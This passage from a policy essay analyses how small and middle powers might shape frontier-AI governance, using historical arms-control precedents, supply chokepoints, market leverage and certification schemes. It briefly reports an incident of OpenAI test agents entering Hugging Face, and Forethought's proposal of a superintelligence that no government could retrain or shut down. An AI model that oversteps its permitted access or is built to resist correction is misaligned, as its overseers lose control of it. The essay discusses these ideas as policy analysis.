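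An agreement can be worded so loosely that joining it changes nothing. Three earlier weapons initiatives handled this problem in different ways.

### Ireland's resolutions, 1958 to 1961

In October 1958 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to set up a committee to study the danger that more states would acquire nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them at the time. The proposal had little support, so he asked for a vote on only the paragraph that acknowledged the danger, and he withdrew the rest. No state opposed the paragraph, although 44 abstained. He returned with a new text in each of the next three years.

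| Year | What the Irish text proposed | Votes for, against and abstaining | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Recognise the danger (one paragraph) | 37–0–44 | Abstained | For |
| 1959 | Consider an agreement with inspections | 68–0–12 | For | Abstained |
| 1960 | Hold back voluntarily while talks continue | 68–0–26 | Abstained | For |
| 1961 | Negotiate a permanent agreement | Adopted unanimously | For | For |

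The two superpowers kept switching between supporting and resisting the proposal as its wording changed. The United States had nuclear weapons on its allies' territory and wanted to keep them there. The Soviet Union objected to the 1959 text because it allowed this, provided that American forces kept control of the weapons. In 1960 Aiken asked for immediate voluntary restraint. Moscow liked this, but Washington did not, because nobody could inspect it. Under the 1961 text, states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them, and other states would promise not to make or acquire any.

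Those two promises became the core of the NPT, but only after the superpowers had argued for years, mainly over a plan for a NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made an agreement more urgent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and Aiken was the first to sign the treaty in Moscow in July 1968.

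Ireland found wording that both superpowers could vote for at a time when they agreed on very little. It did not write the treaty and could not have forced anyone to negotiate.

### Six leaders and the test ban

In May 1984, six months after the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. An international network of legislators had brought them together. The six countries came from five continents and did not all belong to one bloc, so by the usual standards this was better recruitment than Norway's and Finland's.

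The Six-Nation Initiative also offered practical help. In October 1985 its leaders asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to suspend nuclear tests for a year and offered to help monitor the suspension. At Ixtapa in Mexico in August 1986, they proposed that experts from their countries work with American and Soviet scientists at the test sites, and that instruments be used to detect explosions elsewhere in both countries.

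Gorbachev, who had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, welcomed the offer. The Reagan administration declined it and continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

The six leaders had answered at least part of the old American objection that underground tests were hard to verify. But the administration also refused because it held that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, an objection that better monitoring could not address.

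In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, seismologists from many countries began designing a system for exchanging earthquake data, which they tried out worldwide in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When the United States changed its mind about a test ban after the Cold War, the negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could build on this system. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its monitoring network operates and has detected every North Korean nuclear test.

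### The Ottawa treaty

By the mid-1990s, anti-personnel landmines were killing and injuring thousands of civilians a year, often long after the wars had ended. In May 1996, a conference that worked by consensus agreed only on modest restrictions. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

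Austria drafted the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Campaigners and the Red Cross publicised the injuries mines caused and kept pressure on governments, while supporters of a ban held a series of meetings outside the UN. At the final negotiations in Oslo that September, a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

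Russia, China, India and the United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, and they were the great powers that most wanted to keep them. Members still destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and for many years the United States largely acted as though the ban partly applied to it. In 2024, however, it began supplying anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all because they feared Russia. Eight months before Stubb launched the Call, his own country had abandoned the best-known treaty that middle powers had made without the great powers. The Finnish government's reason for leaving was that its neighbour had kept the weapon, which is the reason the stag hunt would predict.

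### Why only one of them moved both superpowers

Ireland asked the superpowers for something they already partly wanted. Both preferred a world with few nuclear states, and most of the sacrifice fell on countries that did not yet have the bomb. The six leaders wanted the superpowers themselves to stop nuclear testing, which one superpower considered essential to continue. Their verification offer was better prepared than anything Ireland had proposed, but verification was a smaller obstacle than that superpower's unwillingness to stop testing.

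Aiken also kept rewriting his text until both powers could accept it. In Oslo, by contrast, supporters of a mine ban preferred a treaty without the United States to one with the exceptions it wanted. That made sense for mines, because a country that gives them up makes its own fields safer even if the United States doesn't join. It would make much less sense for frontier AI, because a treaty among the 20 countries of the Call would bind hardly any of the companies that build the most capable models.

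Three cases are too few for a firm rule, and luck and domestic politics mattered in all of them. Still, they suggest that some parts of the Call have better prospects than others. Reporting serious incidents resembles the Irish case, since the United States and China have already agreed to warn each other, and American developers now have to report security incidents at home. Keeping dangerous models from criminals also resembles the Irish case. An institution that verifies limits is closer to the test ban, because it would restrain the leading powers in an activity they value. Norway and Finland might therefore do best to start with a common definition of an incident, which Washington and Beijing still lack, and propose it again every year with improved wording.

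Starting an agreement this way would be slow. Almost ten years passed between Ireland's first proposal and the signing of the NPT, and nuclear weapons did not become cheaper to make nearly as fast as AI does. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year for ten years, it would end up about 59,000 times lower, though that extends the estimate a long way. The Ottawa process took only 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing, because its supporters stopped waiting for the countries that matter most for AI.

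The Irish route also has a disadvantage for the states that take it. Both superpowers could accept the 1961 text because it let them keep their own weapons. A middle power that finds an equally acceptable formula for AI may write its own inferior status into the agreement.

### Where states could negotiate

Several forums are open to the initiators, and none of them combines wide membership with the power to decide.

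| Forum | Who takes part | What it could produce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Shared assessments and yearly discussion | No power to set rules; military AI excluded |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Binding decisions | American, Chinese, Russian, British or French veto |
| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies | Common positions and access to models | China is not a member |
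| G20, with Britain in the chair in 2027 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | A political agreement or a standing board | Needs consensus |
| AI summit in Geneva, 2027 | Governments, companies and researchers | Declarations and voluntary promises | Each host changes the agenda |
| China's proposed organisation | States that choose to join | Standards and help for developing countries | The United States is unlikely to join |

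The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel is to inform governments without recommending policies, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panel can still help a government that wants to start an agreement, because its brief on loss of human control lets leaders cite scientists from every region instead of American companies. The brief could then serve as an agreed description of the danger, which is roughly what Aiken obtained in 1958.

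France took AI to the Security Council, which discussed it on 23 September. Amodei proposed to the council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system of evaluations to track progress around the world, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of the article by Zeff and colleagues. The ban is a promising subject for an agreement because no permanent member openly claims a right to biological weapons. A permanent member would probably veto any limit on the models themselves.

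At the G7 summit in Evian in June, discussion turned from safety to access. Trump had just ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards. Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a coalition led by the US, but the summit lunch produced no binding outcome, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said the G7 should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. That is a plan for beating China, so it would be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept a rule that grew out of it.

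The G20 is the smallest group whose regular meetings include both the American and Chinese leaders. Five of its member countries signed the Call (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), as did the head of the European Commission. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and in November his government offered AISI's expertise. Britain's absence from the Call may help him, since he can approach Trump without a text Trump has already rejected. But any member can block a G20 agreement, and at the APEC summit in November Trump repeated his objection to global rules.

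Carney's proposal for a "technology stability" board would suit the G20 well. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. G20 leaders set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, with both the United States and China as members. It has no founding treaty and cannot compel its members. They agree on standards for banks, apply them through their own regulators and review one another's progress. Their banks still compete, so the model fits governments that want both common rules and national AI programmes. But countries can apply the standards late or loosely, and a government under pressure to win an AI race would be tempted to do both. Canada itself sounded half-hearted in September. When reporters asked whether the country was taking a leading role, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the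 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, Karadeglija reports.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit, in Geneva. Earlier summits have had mixed results. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries backed a text on open and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation. These summits are better at getting promises from companies than from rival governments. The Geneva summit could set a deadline for developers to show how they have acted on the promises they made in Paris.

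In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and standards and help developing countries use AI. Governments in Africa or Southeast Asia may find this more attractive than an invitation to restrain technology they do not have. The danger for a country trying to start an agreement is that states form one camp around China and another around the United States, each with its own definition of an incident and its own tests. States that belong to both camps, or to neither, could reduce that risk by insisting that both adopt the same technical text, and Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates are well placed to try.

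### Can declarations change anything without the builders?

According to Reporter.gr, many analysts think a global standards body would have little effect without American and Chinese support. The countries that push hardest for controls mostly use AI and do not host its leading developers. On this view, an agreement among those countries would not stop developers in California or Hangzhou from training the next model.

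Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but expected it to fail as earlier voluntary commitments had unless regulators followed up. Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch similarly fears that years of talks will give companies an excuse to carry on. These critics think that Canada and the European Union could already do more under their own laws, and that a declaration lets leaders look busy.

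When an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded that it changes little. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier and the consequences were global. Støre answered that some leaders have to step forward when the American president says that only beating China matters.

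Micaelsen's reply is honest but weak, since having no alternative does not make a method work. The initiators could make a better case by pointing to the precedents. Aiken's first paragraph changed nothing in 1958 either, and Swedish seismologists spent almost 20 years on a monitoring system before the superpowers were ready to use it. In both cases, people kept working on the details after the speeches. The sceptics are right that the two texts of 2026 contain very little such detail. Neither defines a serious incident or sets a capability threshold, but a group of small states could draft the definition and the threshold without anyone's permission.

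Countries can also meet the critics' demand for enforcement at home while pursuing diplomacy. A country that already requires independent tests under its own law can offer other governments a working rule, and it is less open to charges of hypocrisy. It may also have bargaining power if foreign developers want to sell there.

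## What leverage small and medium powers have

A smaller state can influence what the United States or China does with AI if it can withhold either a product their developers can't easily replace or access to customers those developers want. Several of the states pressing for controls have one or the other, though few can use it freely.

### Supply chokepoints

A supply chokepoint is a product needed for advanced AI that only a few firms or countries can make. In Foreign Affairs, the Oxford AI governance scholar Trager (2026) points to Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025.

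| Product | Main suppliers | Share | What weakens the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, Netherlands | All | Factories keep the machines they already have |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | All | Zeiss sells them to ASML, not to chipmakers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About four-fifths | The third maker, Micron, is American |
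| Light-sensitive chemicals for chipmaking | Japanese firms | About nine-tenths | Buyers can hold stocks and develop substitutes |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, Taiwan | About 70%, and nearly all of the most advanced chips | Taiwan relies on American protection |

If TSMC stopped delivering chips to Nvidia, American developers would notice within months. A halt to Dutch exports of chipmaking machines would take years to have its full effect, although ASML could shorten that time by refusing to service machines it has already sold.

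The Netherlands has almost nothing to withhold directly from American AI companies, because ASML's customers are chipmakers. To deny OpenAI its next generation of chips, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying TSMC, which would punish Taiwan for an American decision. Supply chokepoints therefore work well against Washington only if several states use them together.

The United States also controls part of the technology. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the company's most advanced machines. American firms supply design software and other equipment that TSMC and Samsung need, and US export rules cover many goods made abroad with American technology. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. The United States therefore usually supports a Dutch or Japanese refusal to supply China, but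 if a supplier refused to supply the United States, Washington could cut off its American parts.

Using a chokepoint also gives the customer a reason to stop depending on it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, their owners looked for other sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

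China had more success with rare earths. It controls roughly 70% of global supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. After Beijing announced export controls in 2025, Washington agreed to the truce that paused measures on both sides. This is good evidence that a supplier can win concessions from the United States. But China also had a huge market to offer, where Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue than at home.

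### Access to markets

Many more states have leverage as markets for AI than through control of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. The European Union, for example, matters much more to AI companies as a buyer than as a competitor. It produces about 18% of world output but has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States and 15% in China, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

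A large buyer can set rules that spread beyond its borders. After the EU passed its data protection law in 2016, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy policy to keep their access to Europe. Trager, Harack and colleagues note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the law influenced company policies and regulation in at least 120 countries. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which requires developers that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based.

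A developer can also respond to a rule by leaving the market. Suppose complying would cost it 5% of its total revenue in tests and delays. If a group of states that provides 25% of its revenue applies the rule, the developer does better to comply, ignoring the cost of serving those customers. If a single state that provides 2% applies the rule alone, the developer does better to leave. Even a big market can lose access to models. In 2024, Meta withheld new models from the EU and blamed uncertainty about regulation. Withdrawal might hurt customers who depend on a model more than it hurts the company.

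Market access conditions that apply only to released models also miss risks that arise during testing. OpenAI was still testing the agents that entered Hugging Face and had not put them on sale anywhere, so such conditions would not have covered them. Importing states would have to ask how a company develops and tests its models as well as what it sells, and development and testing are harder to check from abroad.

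### Certifying states

Trager wants to combine both kinds of leverage in a new standards body. His scheme has five steps:

1. Leaders found the body through a declaration at a summit, or ministers do so in a joint statement. They don't need a treaty.
2. The members agree on safety standards, which might include a ban on models that pose severe biological risks and a rule that AI may develop its own successors only under strict oversight and if people can stop it.
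3. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator applies them to companies.
4. The body judges whether each state's laws and regulators meet the standards. It certifies those that do and names those that don't.
5. Members refuse to buy AI products from states that fail, and refuse to sell them chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.

If a country has no law requiring its developers to report serious incidents, the body can find this out by reading the country's published laws, without sending anyone to a laboratory. It then puts the country on a list, after which a German bank may no longer buy a chatbot trained there and a South Korean company may no longer ship memory chips to its data centres. These restrictions hurt even the country's most careful developer, so it has a reason to lobby its government for a better law.

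It is easier to verify that a country has passed a law than that companies follow it. To check compliance, Trager would use information from firms that rent out computing power, which could analyse activity on their systems and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of his essay. If every member imposed the same duty, no provider would lose customers to a less strict competitor. The body could later add a global register of computing power. Trager concedes that none of this would match nuclear inspections, and that it would miss secret state programmes unless inspectors also tracked chips and visited sites.

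Under the certification scheme that Trager and eleven co-authors proposed in 2023, states would license developers, large data centres, and any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement would instead forbid most training above that threshold. Under certification, a developer could train a model of any size at a European gigafactory, provided that a competent regulator had approved the project.

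National regulators would deal with the companies, which protects secrets from foreign inspectors. A state too poor to build a regulator could ask the international body to monitor its firms. The scheme leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence use, because Trager and colleagues expect progress on regulating it to be slower. That is understandable, but rivals fear these systems most.

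Members would also have to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified themselves. This would make punishment the default, whereas states normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a cheat. A state that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules. But if one key market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could revert to its weaker, voluntary form or collapse.

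Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join if enough of their trading partners did, partly because membership would help them sell their technology abroad. He would give both permanent places in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting them from the rules. This may be necessary to get them to join, but either country could then presumably block its own listing, since decisions would require consensus.

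Trager would start the body he proposes without any countries that stayed out. Their companies would still have to meet its standards to keep access to customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. Britain, which is about to take over the G20 presidency, is one possible founder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report based on a Politico article, describes a two-stage British plan. Companies would largely enforce the first standards themselves, and formal global rules would follow. The plan aims for a summit in Manchester in November 2027, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of parliament that this "would be too late" for agreeing on safeguards. Trager believes states could set up the new body within months.

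### What the lists did for money laundering

Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. G7 leaders founded it in 1989 with one short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

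The task force reviews each country's laws and judges how well they work by 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. A country with serious gaps goes on the grey list, and the worst cases go on the black list. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with countries on the black list. Banks often go further and stop doing business there, because a mistake can bring fines in the billions and lose them the relationships they need to clear payments in dollars.

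Evidence supports Trager's view that the task force is especially effective at changing how states behave. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the grey list reduced capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and increased its prosecutions and fines to get off it.

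The standards' effect on crime is much less certain. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that rules against money laundering had affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances, while compliance cost banks and businesses over a hundred times the sums recovered. Charities and migrant workers have also lost access to banks that found poor countries too risky to serve. An AI body could fail in the same way if governments passed the required laws and companies produced the required paperwork without making models safer.

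The task force has also listed mainly weaker states. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on its black list. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine asked it to.

Fortune (2026) published a similar argument for the task force as a model, on the grounds that private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, much as banks run the financial system, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to state programmes with identifiable facilities. This is a fair point about the industry, but banks fear the task force's lists largely because they need dollars and American regulators can punish them. The United States would be one of the states that AI rules were supposed to restrain. Unless it joined, a European or Asian coalition would have to threaten punishment itself.

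Aviation is a closer parallel for a body that needs support from both the United States and China. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits governments. The United States can keep out airlines from countries that fall short, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the minimum standards. Both countries have an interest in preventing crashes, and neither expects to gain a decisive advantage by flying less safely.

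### Conditions for companies

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose using market access as leverage without certifying any government. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. These countries would also share laboratories and systems for monitoring incidents, and agree on red lines for frontier development in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

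Under LaForge and Orr's plan, an American developer could qualify even if its government rejected the plan. Several American developers have already promised some independent testing in the Paris Call. Trager's plan would exclude every developer in an uncertified country, so companies could not qualify on their own, and their government would come under pressure to act. LaForge and Orr's plan is therefore easier to start, but Trager's would change more if it succeeded.

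Their plan also requires more technical skill from the importing states than Trager's does. The body Trager proposes mainly has to judge governments, but a coalition that audits companies needs people who can test a frontier model and a developer willing to give them access. Britain lost access to new American models in September, which showed how quickly Washington can interrupt such testing. The importing states could ban an untested model from their markets, but they would then have to do without it.

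States could combine the two plans by first requiring tests from companies and later accepting a certified government's tests in place of their own. Companies would then not have to repeat the same audit in 30 countries.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The "asi-prevention" proposal of 2025 would use the same leverage to stop any country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Its supporters reason that middle powers can neither win the race nor make it safe. Middle powers that back a great power instead have to trust that power to control the technology and to respect their sovereignty once it dominates the world.

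The coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a state moved further into dangerous research outside an agreed verification system, such as MIRI's, members would jointly escalate from sanctions to embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Scher and colleagues also want export controls against non-members, but their agreement includes the two great powers from the start.

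The trade measures would take effect once the members represented at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. This delay protects early members from having to confront a great power while the group is small. On rough figures for 2025, the European Union and India together would just meet both thresholds, with about 21% of output and 23% of population. Without India, the EU would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and at least one more country to reach the population threshold.

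In the earlier worked example, with risks of 2% and 3%, a state that races alone can expect 7.8, compared with 6 under mutual restraint. Such penalties would remove the temptation to race alone if they exceeded 1.8, and at about 1.9 they would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. That is less than a fifth of the prize of 10. But if a government came to see the race as a contest for permanent dominance and valued the prize at 100, racing alone would be worth 96, and the penalty would have to exceed 90.

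Supporters of the proposal accept that this makes timing critical. Economic pressure might work while superintelligence seems distant, but a great power that expects it within a few years might endure almost any embargo. That leaves the threat of force, which raises the same problem as MAIM, except that most of the states making the threat would have no nuclear weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* adds that Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was honouring it. A coalition could punish both countries without giving either a reason to trust the other, so it would still need the checks that the great powers have not agreed to.

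### Helping Washington for a price

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, probably leaving other countries far behind. It argues that the United States needs allies to beat China, so allied democracies should help it and insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return.

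To hold the United States to the bargain, small and medium powers could host secure data centres for American companies, buy large stakes in those companies, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also need an alternative partner. Forethought suggests China, to which they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington denied them access, though it admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Later, allies might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

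Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous, because much of AI's value comes from combining it with factories, expertise and workers outside the United States. If it isn't, Forethought wants them to demand a pause or, failing that, a superintelligence that would refuse to help any government crush them. This guarantee would be binding only if no American government could retrain the system or switch it off. That would contradict the Call's demand for human control, and Forethought acknowledges that it might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard to verify.

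Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* also urges a turn from global governance to national interests. In an interview with Reed, Leicht favoured integrating supply chains across the whole American alliance, with each country doing what it does best. He worries about what a state could do with a lead of even two to six months over its allies.

The disagreement with the prevention coalition is mainly about whether anyone can stop superintelligence. A country that uses its leverage to seek a ban may end up with neither safety nor access if somebody builds superintelligence anyway, but guaranteed access is worth very little if nobody can control the technology. Governments can give some weight to both possibilities, but they cannot promise Washington a steady supply of chips while credibly threatening to cut off that supply over safety. As a middle course, they could ask for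 incident reports and independent tests in return for cooperation, which is compatible with either strategy.

### Can they hold together?

Most of these states train and run their AI on American chips and, often, in American data centres. Trump's June order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models showed that these states could lose access. American companies also depend on foreign suppliers and customers, but they can cut off a chatbot overnight, much faster than a supplier could withdraw a lithography machine. A government planning to use its leverage would therefore benefit from securing alternatives first. One option is Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) reports that they are approaching American capabilities at a much lower cost, and that China's new World AI Cooperation Organization already has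 38 countries. But a coalition that relied on China to escape American pressure would still depend on a foreign power.

Great powers can also retaliate against members one at a time. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. The United States has at least as many ways to apply such pressure, including tariffs and threats to withdraw military protection. Members could agree to share the losses, and the EU has had a law since 2023 that allows joint countermeasures against economic coercion. No comparable arrangement protects Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which depend most on American troops or weapons.

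Pressure of this kind encourages defection. Any member that resumes sales while the others hold back gains customers and the goodwill of a great power. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" rule, which bars members from approving a sale that another member has refused. Supporters of the prevention coalition suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, but admit that penalties won't be enough. They think the coalition would last only if its leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival. Bremmer (2026), a political scientist, warns that if middle powers fail to act, the United States and China will tie other states into bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security. Leaving those deals would be harder than refusing them now.

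The members' own AI ambitions cause another problem. France can support Trager's scheme without changing its plans if it can be certified and keep building. Under the prevention coalition, it would eventually have to stop, and its partners would suspect it of wanting a ban only on models better than its own. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests that Britain and Canada stay out of the race to build AGI and concentrate on applying AI in farming, shipbuilding and health care. Forethought also advises against trying to build frontier models. A country that followed this advice would have less to lose from strict limits but would depend even more on foreign models, so it would need firm promises of access before agreeing to those limits.

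Foreign Policy's *Middle Powers Can’t Shape the Global Order* (2026) argues that middle powers can reduce their exposure to the great powers by cooperating, but gain little influence over a world the great powers dominate. Brookings is more hopeful that they can keep some freedom of choice by working together. For AI, the sceptical view seems right about a ban on superintelligence but too pessimistic about tests and incident reports, because companies have already accepted some of these and complying would cost them little compared with losing several large markets.

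### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the US State Department announced that nine countries had joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All nine belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy and computer networks that AI supply chains depend on.

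Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had already signed the Call. The texts are compatible, since a country can protect its chip shipments and still want independent tests of the models that run on the chips. They would conflict if the country tried to use its leverage on Washington, because the declaration calls for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions". A threat to withhold materials until the United States accepted common AI standards would be hard to distinguish from either.

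The countries that control the main chokepoints are also divided between the two texts. The Netherlands and Germany were among the first to sign the Call but are not among the declaration's ten signatories. Japan and South Korea signed the declaration but were not among the Call's first signatories. Taiwan is in neither group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both. Australia has minerals, Singapore has its position in the chip trade, and the Emirates have money and energy, but withholding these could not stop a frontier training run in California.

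Signing did not give Singapore much protection either. The day after the State Department's announcement, the United States treated Singapore as a smuggling risk in its new chip rule, although Singapore had just promised to help stop smuggling. Forethought's strategy depends on allies getting something firm in return for their help, but Singapore promised its help before getting that.

The declaration probably matters more to the Emirates in practice than the Call does. The country is building a very large data-centre complex with American chips, and Washington can delay the shipments, whereas Norway and Finland have nothing comparable to withhold. If the Call's initiators want such states to take risks for common standards, they will have to offer something too, perhaps guaranteed access to European customers for any developer that passes the tests.
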